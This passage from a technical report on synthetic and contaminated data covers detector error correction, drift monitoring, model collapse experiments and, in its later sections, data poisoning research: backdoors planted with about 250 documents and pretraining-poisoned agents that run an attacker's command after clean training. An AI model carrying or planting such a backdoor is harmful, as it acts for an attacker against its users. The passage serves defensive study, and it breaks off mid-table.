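If a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 21% of a stream, the estimated synthetic share of the stream is p = (0.21 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 20%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). In machine learning, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls it adjusted classify and count.

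Here the raw count is off by only one percentage point, because missed items and false alarms nearly cancel. With these error rates, they cancel exactly when the true share is 25%. Below that, the raw count is too high, and a stream with no synthetic items would appear to contain 5%.

The developer has to measure s and f on items of known origin, and errors in those measurements carry over into the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for language models that grade answers, and give its approximate variance. With n items in the stream, m₀ known genuine items and m₁ known synthetic ones, and q for the flagged share, it is

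[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

With 10,000 images in the stream, 200 known genuine images and 200 known fakes, the estimate is 20% with a 95% margin of about 3.4 points. An unlimited supply of unlabelled images would reduce the margin only to 3.3 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so the insurer should collect more genuine images before more fakes.

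Low shares are harder to estimate. If the true share is 1%, the detector flags 5.8% of the stream, and the insurer must distinguish that from the 5% the detector would flag if every image were genuine. Estimating the share to within half a point would take about 11,000 images known to be genuine. With fewer, the estimate can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a different classifier, replaces negative values with zero.

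Old data is a convenient source of genuine items. To count generated research papers, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) measures the false positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumes that the detector misses nothing. In the insurer's example, that assumption would lower the estimate from 20% to about 17%. Old photographs also predate the image processing in current phones, so the false positive rate on them may be too low. For web text, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates detector error jointly with the synthetic share, so its intervals include the uncertainty in both.

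### When a new generator arrives

The correction assumes that s and f are the same in the stream as in the calibration data. Lee and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased under distribution shift, by which they mean a change in the class shares while the judge's error rates within each class stay fixed. A new generator changes how synthetic items look, which can alter the sensitivity. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) found that with a fixed threshold, both error rates changed on new domains and generators.

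The table shows what happens to an insurer that goes on using 85% and 5% in the formula.

| True share | Actual sensitivity | Actual false positive rate | Flagged | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 5% | 21% | 20% |
| 20% | 45% | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| 40% | 45% | 5% | 21% | 20% |
| 20% | 85% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

In the third row, the share of synthetic images has doubled, but the flagged share and the estimate are the same as before. If sensitivity falls while the share of synthetic images stays constant, as in the second row, the insurer sees an apparent improvement. A phone update that makes genuine photographs look smoother could produce the results in the last row.

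In the extreme case, a detector flags nothing, and no formula can recover the true share of faults from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check with a sensitivity of roughly 20% that raised no flags on one batch that contained faults. González and colleagues tested six estimation methods and found none that was robust to every kind of shift they simulated. They also note that the assumption behind the correction is hard to verify in practice.

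### Comparing new data with a reference sample

A detector can miss fakes from a new generator, so a developer may want a monitor that works without knowing what fakes look like. The monitor compares recent data with a reference sample, a fixed set of data of known origin. An insurer could use 2,000 photographs that its own assessors took as the reference sample.

One common comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A fixed neural network first turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content and texture. A formula called a kernel then gives each pair of pictures a similarity between 0 and 1, for example

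k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²)

where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The monitor averages the similarities and calculates

MMD² = average within the reference + average within the new data − 2 × average across the two

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, MMD² is 0.06. To test whether chance could explain this value, the monitor pools all the pictures, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD², repeating this perhaps 999 times. If only 4 of the random splits give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 5/1,000. Pictures from the same claim resemble each other, so each random split has to keep them together.

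With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD detects any change in the distribution of the network's features. It cannot detect changes that don't affect those features, such as faint generator noise that disappears when the pipeline shrinks the image. It is also weak at detecting small additions, because if a fraction p of the new data comes from a different source, MMD² is only p² times its value when all the new data comes from that source. A 5% share gives 1/400 of the full value, and 20 poisoned images among 20,000 give a millionth.

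A developer can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. The developer labels reference pictures "old" and recent ones "new", trains on half of each set, and measures accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out pictures, an accuracy above about 52.6% would occur by chance 5% of the time.

Accuracy also puts a lower limit on the size of the change. Garland uses the relation TV ≥ 2a − 1, where a is the true accuracy on equal numbers of both kinds, so 60% means a TV of at least 0.2. An accuracy near 50% does not show that TV is small, because the classifier may be poor. If 5% of recent pictures are synthetic and the rest are as before, even the best possible classifier reaches only 52.5%, and the test would miss the change about half the time. The developer should therefore also look at the pictures classified as new with the most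 confidence. These may be fakes, but they may equally show snow or have the file format of an updated app.

The monitor can also estimate how the shares of damage classes have changed from the damage model's own predictions. González and colleagues describe a popular method by Saerens and colleagues. It starts from the class shares in the training data and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the model's probabilities for every picture to the current estimate of the shares.
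2. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate.

Suppose shattered glass made up 5% of the training data and the current estimate for the stream is 10%. If the model originally gave a picture a 50% chance of showing shattered glass, the adjusted chance is about 68%. These updates repeat until the estimate settles.

This method works if the pictures within each class look as they did in training and the model's probabilities were accurate there. It can react even to fakes that look entirely real, because they still add to the count of a class. In the first section's example, 50 fraudsters join 1,000 honest customers with broken windscreens. If the insurer receives 20,000 claims in a normal month, the share of shattered glass rises from 5% to about 5.24%. Chance alone moves the monthly share by about 0.15 percentage points, so this increase is barely visible, and a hailstorm would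 produce a much larger one.

### Calibrating alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so a monitor that runs it every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the insurer wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 365 tests, it can divide 5% by 365 and raise an alarm only when the p-value is at or below the result, about 0.00014. The MMD test then needs at least 7,299 random splits, because with 999 the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With the stricter threshold, the monitor also detects real changes later or misses them.

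A developer who adds new pictures to a dataset each day, retests the whole set, and stops at the first p-value below 5% will eventually get an alarm even if nothing changes. Testing by betting avoids this, and *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* mentions it as a way to make the trade-off between speed and certainty explicit.

The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1. It takes one new picture and one unused reference picture in random order, and a classifier trained on earlier pairs guesses which is new. The monitor stakes 10% of its capital on each guess, gaining that amount if the guess is right and losing it if the guess is wrong. If the new pictures follow the same distribution as the reference pictures, each guess has a 50% chance of being right and the capital does not grow on average. The chance that it reaches 20 is then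 at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If the classifier guesses right 60% of the time, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 200 pairs.

These guarantees cover false alarms caused by chance, but real streams also change for harmless reasons. Winter photographs are darker than summer ones, and with enough data any test will detect the difference. A sensible insurer would run the monitor on data from past months in which later checks found no problem, compare January with earlier Januaries, and set the threshold so that its staff can investigate every alarm. This requires the pipeline to keep old inputs, or at least their features, and to record every change to the app.

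### From changed inputs to errors

Inputs can change without reducing accuracy. Suppose the share of photographs taken at night rises from 10% to 30%. Every monitor above may raise an alarm, but if the damage model is right on 90% of both night and day pictures, its accuracy stays at 90%. If it were better on night pictures, accuracy would rise. As long as the correct answer for each picture stays the same, accuracy cannot change by more than the TV distance between the old and new inputs. This limit does not apply to the fake windscreens, because they change the correct answer while hardly altering the inputs.

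A similar bound applies to the detector itself when generators change. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, state it in its standard form:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The bound applies to a class of detectors, such as all those that training could produce from one neural network. The term ½d measures the distance between the old data and the new. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of detectors in the class, between how often the two disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new. The term λ is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single detector in the class can achieve.

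The proof compares the trained detector with an ideal detector, the one that achieves λ. On new data, the trained detector is wrong only where the ideal detector is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new data exceeds the rate on old data by at most ½d. On old data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

If the error on old data is 3%, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, the error on new data is at most 15%. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error may not have risen at all. The bound may also be too loose to be useful, because if 1% of the new items are synthetic, a detector that misses all of them can still have a total error of 1%.

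A developer can estimate ½d from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires correct labels for the new data. Kristanto and colleagues call a change of generator a form of covariate shift, which is reasonable as long as the new fakes carry some trace. If they carry none, no detector does well on them, and λ rises, which the monitor can't measure.

### Why some labels are necessary

Unlabelled data can show that a model's inputs have changed, and roughly how, but inferring the model's accuracy from that change requires an assumption. Suppose two months contain exactly the same photographs, including 50 extra windscreen pictures. In one month, honest customers sent those pictures after a hailstorm. In the other, fraudsters generated them. The model is right about the 50 pictures in one month and wrong in the other, but any monitor that uses only the pictures and the model's outputs must give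 the same result for both.

A common assumption is that the model's confidence is accurate, so that an average confidence of 90% means 90% of its answers are correct. González and colleagues note that a classifier generally cannot be well calibrated on two samples with different class proportions. Convincing fakes of damage break the assumption more directly, because the model's confidence is as high for them as for real damage.

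The alternative is to check a small random sample and count the fakes directly. If 20% of an insurer's claims contain synthetic images and it inspects 400 claims, direct counting gives a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. If the insurer instead uses those 400 labels to measure the detector's error rates and then runs the detector on a very large stream, the margin falls to about 3.1 points. At a true share of 1%, direct counting is better, with a margin of about 1 point against 2.7. Lee and colleagues also find that correcting an automatic judge helps most when the true share is near one half. In their main comparison, none of seven language models was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Direct counting also remains valid when a new generator appears, because it does not depend on the detector's sensitivity.

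To notice a fall in sensitivity, the insurer has to inspect claims that the detector did not flag. In the base-rate example, 5 of 9,707 unflagged images are synthetic, and a random check of 300 of these unflagged images has a 14% chance of finding at least one. If sensitivity drops from 95% to 45%, the chance rises to 82%. An insurer that inspects only flagged claims would never see the missed images, only a slight fall in the number of flags.

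The insurer has to pick claims at random and inspect the cars before it pays. Garage records cannot replace this sample, because a fraudster with an undamaged car may take the money and never visit a garage. Inspections take time, so input monitors are still useful for deciding when to order more.

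## Experiments on contaminated and poisoned training data

The theory of model collapse predicts that generated data does the most harm when it replaces real data, and that rare cases disappear first. Experiments on neural networks broadly support both predictions, but in other experiments generated text improved a model.

### Medical records and X-rays

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeatedly trained language models on clinical text that earlier models had written. They began with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on real documents and had it write an equally large synthetic set. For the next generation, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on the synthetic set alone. Restarting from the original model each time rules out training one model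 for too long as the cause of the damage.

With 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 in the first synthetic set and 222 in the fourth. The sample of fourth-generation radiology reports did not mention masses, nodules or fractures, and mostly mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. Two physicians edited discharge summaries for 25 patients until the text was acceptable, rewriting 57% of the output of the model trained on real summaries and 88% of the output of the third and fourth generations.

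Counting distinct words can miss this kind of loss. He and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. The vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but many of the added words were irrelevant to the patients, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

Another experiment kept the same 9,781 real X-rays and replaced only the accompanying reports. After four generations, the share of reports that were unique had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%, and the rate of all-clear reports for images with confirmed disease had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%. The details need some caution because the paper's figures for collapsed lungs are inconsistent. In one passage detection falls from 82% to 30%, and in another the model finds a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. Still, an insurer whose archive pairs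 real photographs with model-written damage reports is in a similar position.

He and colleagues then included some real data in every generation. The table shows the results after four generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely words. The original model had a perplexity of about 5.4. The last column gives the distance between the ages of patients in real and generated X-rays.

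| Real share of the data | Perplexity on real reports | Age distance in generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

The first 25% of real data prevents most of the damage to text but none of the damage to patients' ages. He and colleagues conclude that a real share of at least 50–75% may be necessary, but this threshold is hard to apply elsewhere. Each generation in the text experiment had 5,000 reports in total, so a lower real share also meant fewer real reports. The table therefore combines the harm from generated reports with the loss of real ones.

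Adding more generated reports did not help. When the purely synthetic set grew from 5,000 to 25,000 reports over the four generations, perplexity ended at 347 instead of 212. In the regression model discussed earlier, larger batches slow the damage because they reduce chance errors. They did not slow it here, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. The fourth-generation model had a perplexity of only 1.08 on its own output, which means each next word was almost completely predictable, so extra reports probably repeated the same phrases.

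An image generator trained in the same way also lost some conditions. Pneumonia became much less common in its X-rays, while enlarged hearts remained about as common as before. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%.

He and colleagues trained classifiers on either 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic X-rays and tested them on 500 real ones. Training on synthetic images lowered the AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for fractures. They also added 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones and found no consistent improvement. The second comparison is the fairer test of whether synthetic images help, because the amount of real data stays the same.

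*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers milder mixtures, with up to 50% generated text, in models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The experiments deliberately used no quality filter. Larger models tolerated about twice the synthetic share for the same loss of performance. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got worse one or two training rounds before accuracy fell. A rise of more than 50% in calibration error reliably predicted the later loss, so it could serve as an early warning. Developers would have to measure calibration error on data of known origin, because He and colleagues' models became increasingly confident about their own output while getting worse on real text.

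Keeping all the original data and adding to it limits the damage, as the theory predicts. According to the survey *Context Collapse*, experiments have confirmed this for transformers, the networks behind most language models, and for diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

### Generated text that improves a model

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports much larger experiments, covering over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, all trained from scratch in a single round. The real text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text, either by rephrasing pages from the crawl or by writing textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

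With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds crawl reached the same loss (prediction error on held-out text) 5 to 10 times faster than the crawl alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than the crawl, and textbook text alone was clearly worse. For a model with a billion parameters, a mixture with one-third textbook text was better than pure crawl after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbook text was still worse.

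This seems to conflict with Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem, but the language model they found was harmed by a 1% share was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The larger study tested shares from 0.5% to 100% and found the lowest loss at about 30% for high-quality rephrased text. For textbook text, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

One reason for the disagreement is that the theorem treats real data as a noisy but unbiased sample of what the model should learn. An unfiltered crawl is a poor sample of good writing, so a model can gain from clearer versions of the same pages. The crawl's word frequencies were closer to those of the test texts than the rephrased text's were, so matching vocabulary does not explain why the rephrased text helped.

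In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages that had passed only basic filters. The model first identified the purpose of each page and then wrote an improved version. The researchers combined the best 10% of the rewritten pages, according to a quality classifier, with the best 10% of the originals. About 82% of the rewritten text came from pages that the usual quality filter would have discarded.

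The table shows average scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
| Both | 29.9 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| Best original pages from a crawl twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

The mixture outperformed even a doubled supply of real pages. At 3 billion parameters, however, this required tuning the share of rewritten text. A mixture with 40% rewritten text scored 37.5, while an equal mixture scored only 0.2 points higher than the original pages.

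These results are compatible with the medical ones. A rewriting model starts from an existing web page, which can supply facts that the model lacks, whereas the medical loop received no new information after the first generation. Nguyen and colleagues also filtered the output and kept the real pages. High-quality text was so scarce that their models trained on it up to four times, so the rewritten pages were partly a substitute for training on the same pages again.

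A stronger generator can help too. Li and Zou trained small language models first on synthetic text and then on a fixed amount of real text. High-quality synthetic text consistently lowered the loss compared with real text alone, and more of it lowered the loss further. But a larger generator does not always produce better text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but a generator with 70 billion brought no further gain and did worse on one of the two kinds of rephrasing.

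The evidence on the size of the trained model is also mixed. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* found larger models more tolerant of generated text, but in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* the advantage of adding one-third textbook text appeared to shrink as models grew, a result that fits Dohmatob and colleagues' prediction better. A developer would have to test the mixture at more than one model size.

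Neither pretraining study rules out a loss of rare cases, because both report averages, and an average can improve while a model becomes less accurate on facts that few pages mention. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found a slightly narrower range of words in the synthetic text, and it covers only one round of training.

Because of these differences, the label "synthetic" is too coarse for a data pipeline. The record should also show whether the generator rewrote an existing document or wrote from a short prompt, and should link each rewritten item to its original. The developer can then vary the share of each kind separately and check the facts in rewritten items against the originals.

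### Scoring a corpus before training

He and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps the synthetic items most similar to real ones and the most unusual real items. With 25% real data, the filter improved the quality of generated X-rays by 40%, almost as much as raising the real share to 50% without a filter. But using it requires knowing which items are real, and developers who collect text from the web usually don't know this.

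Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for text of unknown origin. It applies to a whole corpus or a large piece of one, and uses three statistics:

- **Lexical diversity** is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to be lower in generated text.
- **The tail of word sequences** shows how quickly frequency falls from common phrases to rare ones. Generated text tends to contain fewer rare phrases, which makes the fall steeper.
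- **Disagreement between models** is the variance in how predictable three small language models find the same text. They tend to agree more about generated text than about human text.

The software averages each statistic over the documents, leaving out the most extreme values. It then compares the three averages, written together as f, with a reference sample of text from before generative models were in wide use. If μ is the reference mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the statistics vary and how they vary together, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

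distance = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ]

The covariance matrix keeps the score from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two of the statistics have a correlation of 0.8 in human text. A corpus two standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of 2.1, because the two usually rise together, but the distance is 6.3 if the corpus is two above on one and two below on the other. The score counts deviations in either direction, so it could also react to a growing vocabulary like the one in the glaucoma notes. It could also react to unusual human writing.

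Myakala and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of clean samples, but it flagged 21% of the clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic ones. They had derived it from the same 15 documents that they used to estimate μ and Σ. When they used a separate set of 100 clean documents for the threshold, the false positive rate was between 4% and 7% for every type of text. However, most of the clean texts came from templates, so the rates for real contracts or medical notes could differ.

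The other tests are also very small. In the main one, Myakala and colleagues built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from a few clean sentences and repetitive templates, and checked whether the score ranked them by their synthetic share. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but lexical diversity alone reached 0.97. Crude templates mainly reduce vocabulary, so this test provides little evidence about whether the combined score works on fluent text.

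Myakala and colleagues tested whether filtering helps training by putting eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70% synthetic. They removed the highest-scoring parts and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. Without filtering, the model recalled all eight facts with one type of synthetic text and seven with the other, which left almost no room for improvement. After they removed 75% of the corpus, recall fell to six and five facts because the filter had begun to delete the facts. They report that they found no training benefit and that a better test is needed.

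The three language models are also slow, and would take roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on a single processor core. Using them only for borderline parts of the corpus cuts this time by about 62%. Graphics processors should reduce it further, although the researchers did not measure by how much.

Even an accurate score would not show whether the synthetic text is harmful. SynthSentry might well score Nguyen and colleagues' rewritten pages as synthetic, and removing those pages would have made their models worse. The score is probably more useful for choosing which parts of a corpus to inspect than for deleting text automatically.

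### Large models and unfiltered text

Every filter discards some useful text, and this loss matters more as available compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with and without standard filters. The loosest of the five filters kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%.

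Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on a sample of 670 million tokens of unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. The researchers also added junk to the sample. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models, and pages with shuffled words even helped them, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

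This tolerance requires a great deal of compute. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens to outperform a model trained on the filtered version, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest current training runs. The projection extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive and covers only one of the five filters.

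The result also provides little evidence about generated content, because the crawl dates from before 2023. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether the growing share of AI-generated pages will be harmful. They expect large models to cope with unfamiliar inputs but not with wrong answers, for example if many pages named Copenhagen as the capital of France. These are the covariate shift and concept shift described in the first section. In a brief search of the crawl, they found far more pages that supported the correct answers to exam questions than contradicted them.

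Fluent generated text with factual errors and convincing pictures of damage that never happened are therefore more serious problems than random letters. An insurer also trains much smaller models than the ones that benefited here, so it can't count on the same tolerance.

Mohri et al. and Nguyen et al. agree that discarded web pages contain useful information. A developer can extract it with a very large training run, or by first using another model to rewrite the pages.

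### Traits that pass through a filter

A model can also acquire something from generated data that no reader would find in it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, study an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
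2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Nief and colleagues found that this effect, called subliminal learning, is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, the share was 12.9%. Another model,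 Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

The title's claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through a service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. Developers also commonly use LoRA, and many keep the same system prompt in training and in use, so the conditions for the effect are not unusual, although nobody has shown that it causes problems outside such experiments.

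This effect is a reason for data pipelines to record which model generated each item, along with the model's version and system prompt. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used in training, so the record should also identify the generation run. Suppose an insurer trains a model on 10,000 claim letters written by a chatbot, and someone later discovers an unwanted trait in that version of the chatbot. A content filter would probably find nothing wrong with the letters, but the insurer could use the record to remove them and retrain.

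### A few hundred planted documents

Unlike subliminal learning, which happens without anyone intending it, data poisoning is deliberate. Poisoners often try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually don't reveal the backdoor.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

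Souly and colleagues' poisoning attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models and 0.0035% for the smallest, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was similar. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests.

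The numbers 100 and 250 apply to these particular backdoors and are not a general safety limit. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The speed varied between runs for reasons the researchers could not explain. The weakening gives developers some reason to use their most trusted data last, which Li and Zou also recommend on theoretical grounds.

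However, finishing training on clean data is not a dependable remedy. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues studied agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used entirely clean data to train them as agents. This later training used example answers, human preferences and rewards for completed tasks. The poisoned data was meant to create a backdoor that would make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

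The table shows how often the attack still worked at the end. An attack counts as successful if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same task.

| Model size | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker has to insert a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, although frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment and may behave differently. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% and the clean model scored 58.3%, so the developer could not have detected the poisoning from average accuracy. The agents also never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary tasks.

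The agent backdoor needed much more poison than the gibberish one. With the rare trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the tokens) gave a success rate of only 1.4% in a single run with the largest model, compared with 20% in the comparable run where 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The natural trigger was far more effective, but Hu and colleagues did not report results for lower shares with it. Their experiments therefore show that clean later training cannot be trusted to remove a backdoor learned in pretraining, but not that a few hundred documents would be enough to take control of an agent.

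Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models tolerate junk does not show that they resist backdoors, because the study measured average loss, which a backdoor that stays inactive on normal text hardly affects. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. If so, the capacity that lets a model absorb bad data without getting worse on average may also help it preserve a backdoor.

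### Judging a filter by what remains

The percentage of a corpus that a filter removes is almost useless as a measure of protection from poisoning. A filter could discard 90% of a crawl and keep all 250 poisoned documents because they are well written, while a filter that discarded only those 250 would reduce the corpus by a tiny fraction of a percent.

The share of poisoned documents that a filter catches is more informative, but how large that share must be also depends on how many the attacker plants. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with 100 documents. If an attacker plants 250, a filter has to catch 60% of them to leave 100. If the attacker plants 25,000, it has to catch 99.6%, and catching 99% would still leave 250. Better filters still make an attack harder, since each tenfold reduction in the share that gets through means the attacker has to plant ten times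 as many documents.

A random sample can easily miss poison, as the first section noted. If a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a developer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. The same sample would be enough to estimate a 5% share of ordinary contamination to within about half a percentage point.

A filter for synthetic text is no substitute either, because a person can write poison by hand. Even generated poison could get past the detector from the previous section. That detector cuts the synthetic share from 1% to 0.05%, which would leave about 50,000 generated documents in a corpus of 100 million.

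A better test is to insert harmless marked documents at the start of the pipeline and count how many reach the final training set. They should vary in style and quality, since an attacker will try to write documents that pass the filter. The count gives an optimistic estimate of how well the filter would perform against someone who adapts to it. The source records that help a detector group items also let the developer remove everything from a website or account after finding one poisoned document from it.

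Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they consider it more practical to control what an agent can do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command to act, and the system can check that command before it runs. The developer can also isolate the agent from other systems, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to confirm risky actions. For example, an insurer could let an agent prepare a payment but require an employee to release it.

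## Experiments on classifiers and assistants shown synthetic media

A developer can prepare a system for fakes it receives at serving time by putting a detector in front of the task model, or by training the task model itself to handle them.

### A detector in front or a hardened task model

If an insurer uses a separate detector, it can replace the detector when a new generator appears and keep the same damage model. But the damage model will treat every fake that the detector misses as real damage.

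A hardened damage model learns to output "no damage" for an undamaged car with a generated dent, and it can still use enhanced photographs of real dents that a detector would wrongly reject. Its training data is harder to label than a detector's, because someone has to know the car's condition as well as the file's origin.

The experiments below measure how well a system recognises fakes. They are only indirect evidence for the second design, because none tests whether a damage model, or any similar task model, gives better answers after hardening.

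### What a new generator does to a detector

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on 35,000 human artworks and 70,000 images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture. To make these images, software wrote descriptions of 10,000 human artworks that the detectors had not seen, and the new generator made a picture from each description. The fakes matched the human works in subject and style, so differences in content are unlikely to explain any drop in accuracy.

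Each detector used a network that other researchers had trained on general images. Thakur and colleagues left this network unchanged and trained only a final layer that turns its features into a score. They chose each detector's threshold on separate images from the old generators and kept it for the new generator. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of genuine items that the detector does not flag. The table shows the two best detectors and the weakest.

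| Pretrained network | Balanced accuracy, old generators | Balanced accuracy, new generator | New fakes missed | False positive rate in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 8.2% |

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, far more than the other networks did. Its features gave the best results on both tests but did not prevent the drop. Results also varied by style. On average, the five detectors missed about two-thirds of the new fakes in the style of Realism and a quarter of those in the style of Japanese woodblock prints.

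The threshold that best separated human art from the old fakes was too high for many of the new ones, which explains part of the loss. The CLIP detector's AUROC on the new images was still 0.966, so it usually scored a fake higher than a human work. An insurer could choose a lower threshold without seeing any new fakes, for example by accepting a 1% false positive rate on photographs of known origin. Thakur and colleagues do not report how many more fakes this would catch.

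### Many generators and staged training

Training on many generators should help because a cue that works for all of them is less likely to be a quirk of one. Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *IVT-Guard*, built a dataset of 152,000 images, videos and texts, with fakes from 44 generators. They retrained existing detectors on it and tested them on six image generators that were absent from training. Each test used 400 generated images and the same 400 real ones, so the sensitivity follows from the reported accuracies:

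sensitivity = 2 × overall accuracy − accuracy on real images

The table gives averages over the six unfamiliar generators.

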